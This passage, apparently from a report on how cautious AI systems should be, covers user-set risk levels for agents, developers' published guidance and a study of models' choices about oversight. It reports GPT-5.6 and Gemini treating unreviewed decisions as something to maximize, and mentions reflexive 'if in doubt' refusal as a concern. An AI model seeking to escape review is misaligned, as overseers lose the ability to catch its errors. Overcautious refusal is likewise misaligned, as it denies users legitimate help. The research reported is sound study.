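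Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking users for a number from 0 to 10 and assigning them to one of five classes. For an international flight, a user who answers 0 or 1 would arrive six hours early, one who answers 4 to 6 would arrive three hours early, and one who answers 9 or 10 would arrive one hour early. The agent could then adjust to the user's behaviour within each area without carrying the change over to others. They predict that this may work better than learning alone, but they have not tested it. Somebody still has to decide how many hours correspond to each number, so the user's setting depends partly on the developer's judgement.

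None of these methods determines whose attitude to risk a shared program should have. The operator of a flood barrier could set the level of caution in ordinary code, for example as the share of worst cases in a CVaR formula, and use a language model only to gather and summarize the evidence. The level would then stay the same however someone phrased the prompt.

### What developers publish about caution

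Developers also publish general guidance on how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out this guidance for Anthropic's general-access models. They usually prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They make an exception where errors would do so much harm that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does. By that test, an AI system that operates a storm barrier should follow a strict rule.

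Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine human oversight, even when it is confident that its reasoning is right. Claude may therefore have to accept what looks to it like a worse result, as a precaution against its own errors. Opus 5 reasoned similarly in one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios. It preferred being allowed to make 14 out of every 100 decisions without review to an even chance of being allowed 80 or 10, and explained that oversight catches mistakes it cannot detect itself. GPT-5.6 and Gemini treated unreviewed decisions as a quantity to maximize.

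Askell and Carlsmith do not want caution to become a habit of refusing "if in doubt". They also worry that training a model to follow a narrow cautious rule could have broader effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) advises models to limit the damage from their mistakes by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. It also advises them to give users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target and does not claim that the company's models already follow it perfectly.

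Such advice doesn't specify how cautious a model should be. A model can control side effects and express uncertainty whether it values a gamble at 7.5 tokens or 9.5. The degree of caution matters more for a language model than for a human adviser, because thousands of users may rely on the same model. GPT-5.6 gives almost the same answer every time, so its default attitude to risk is in effect a policy for all its users.
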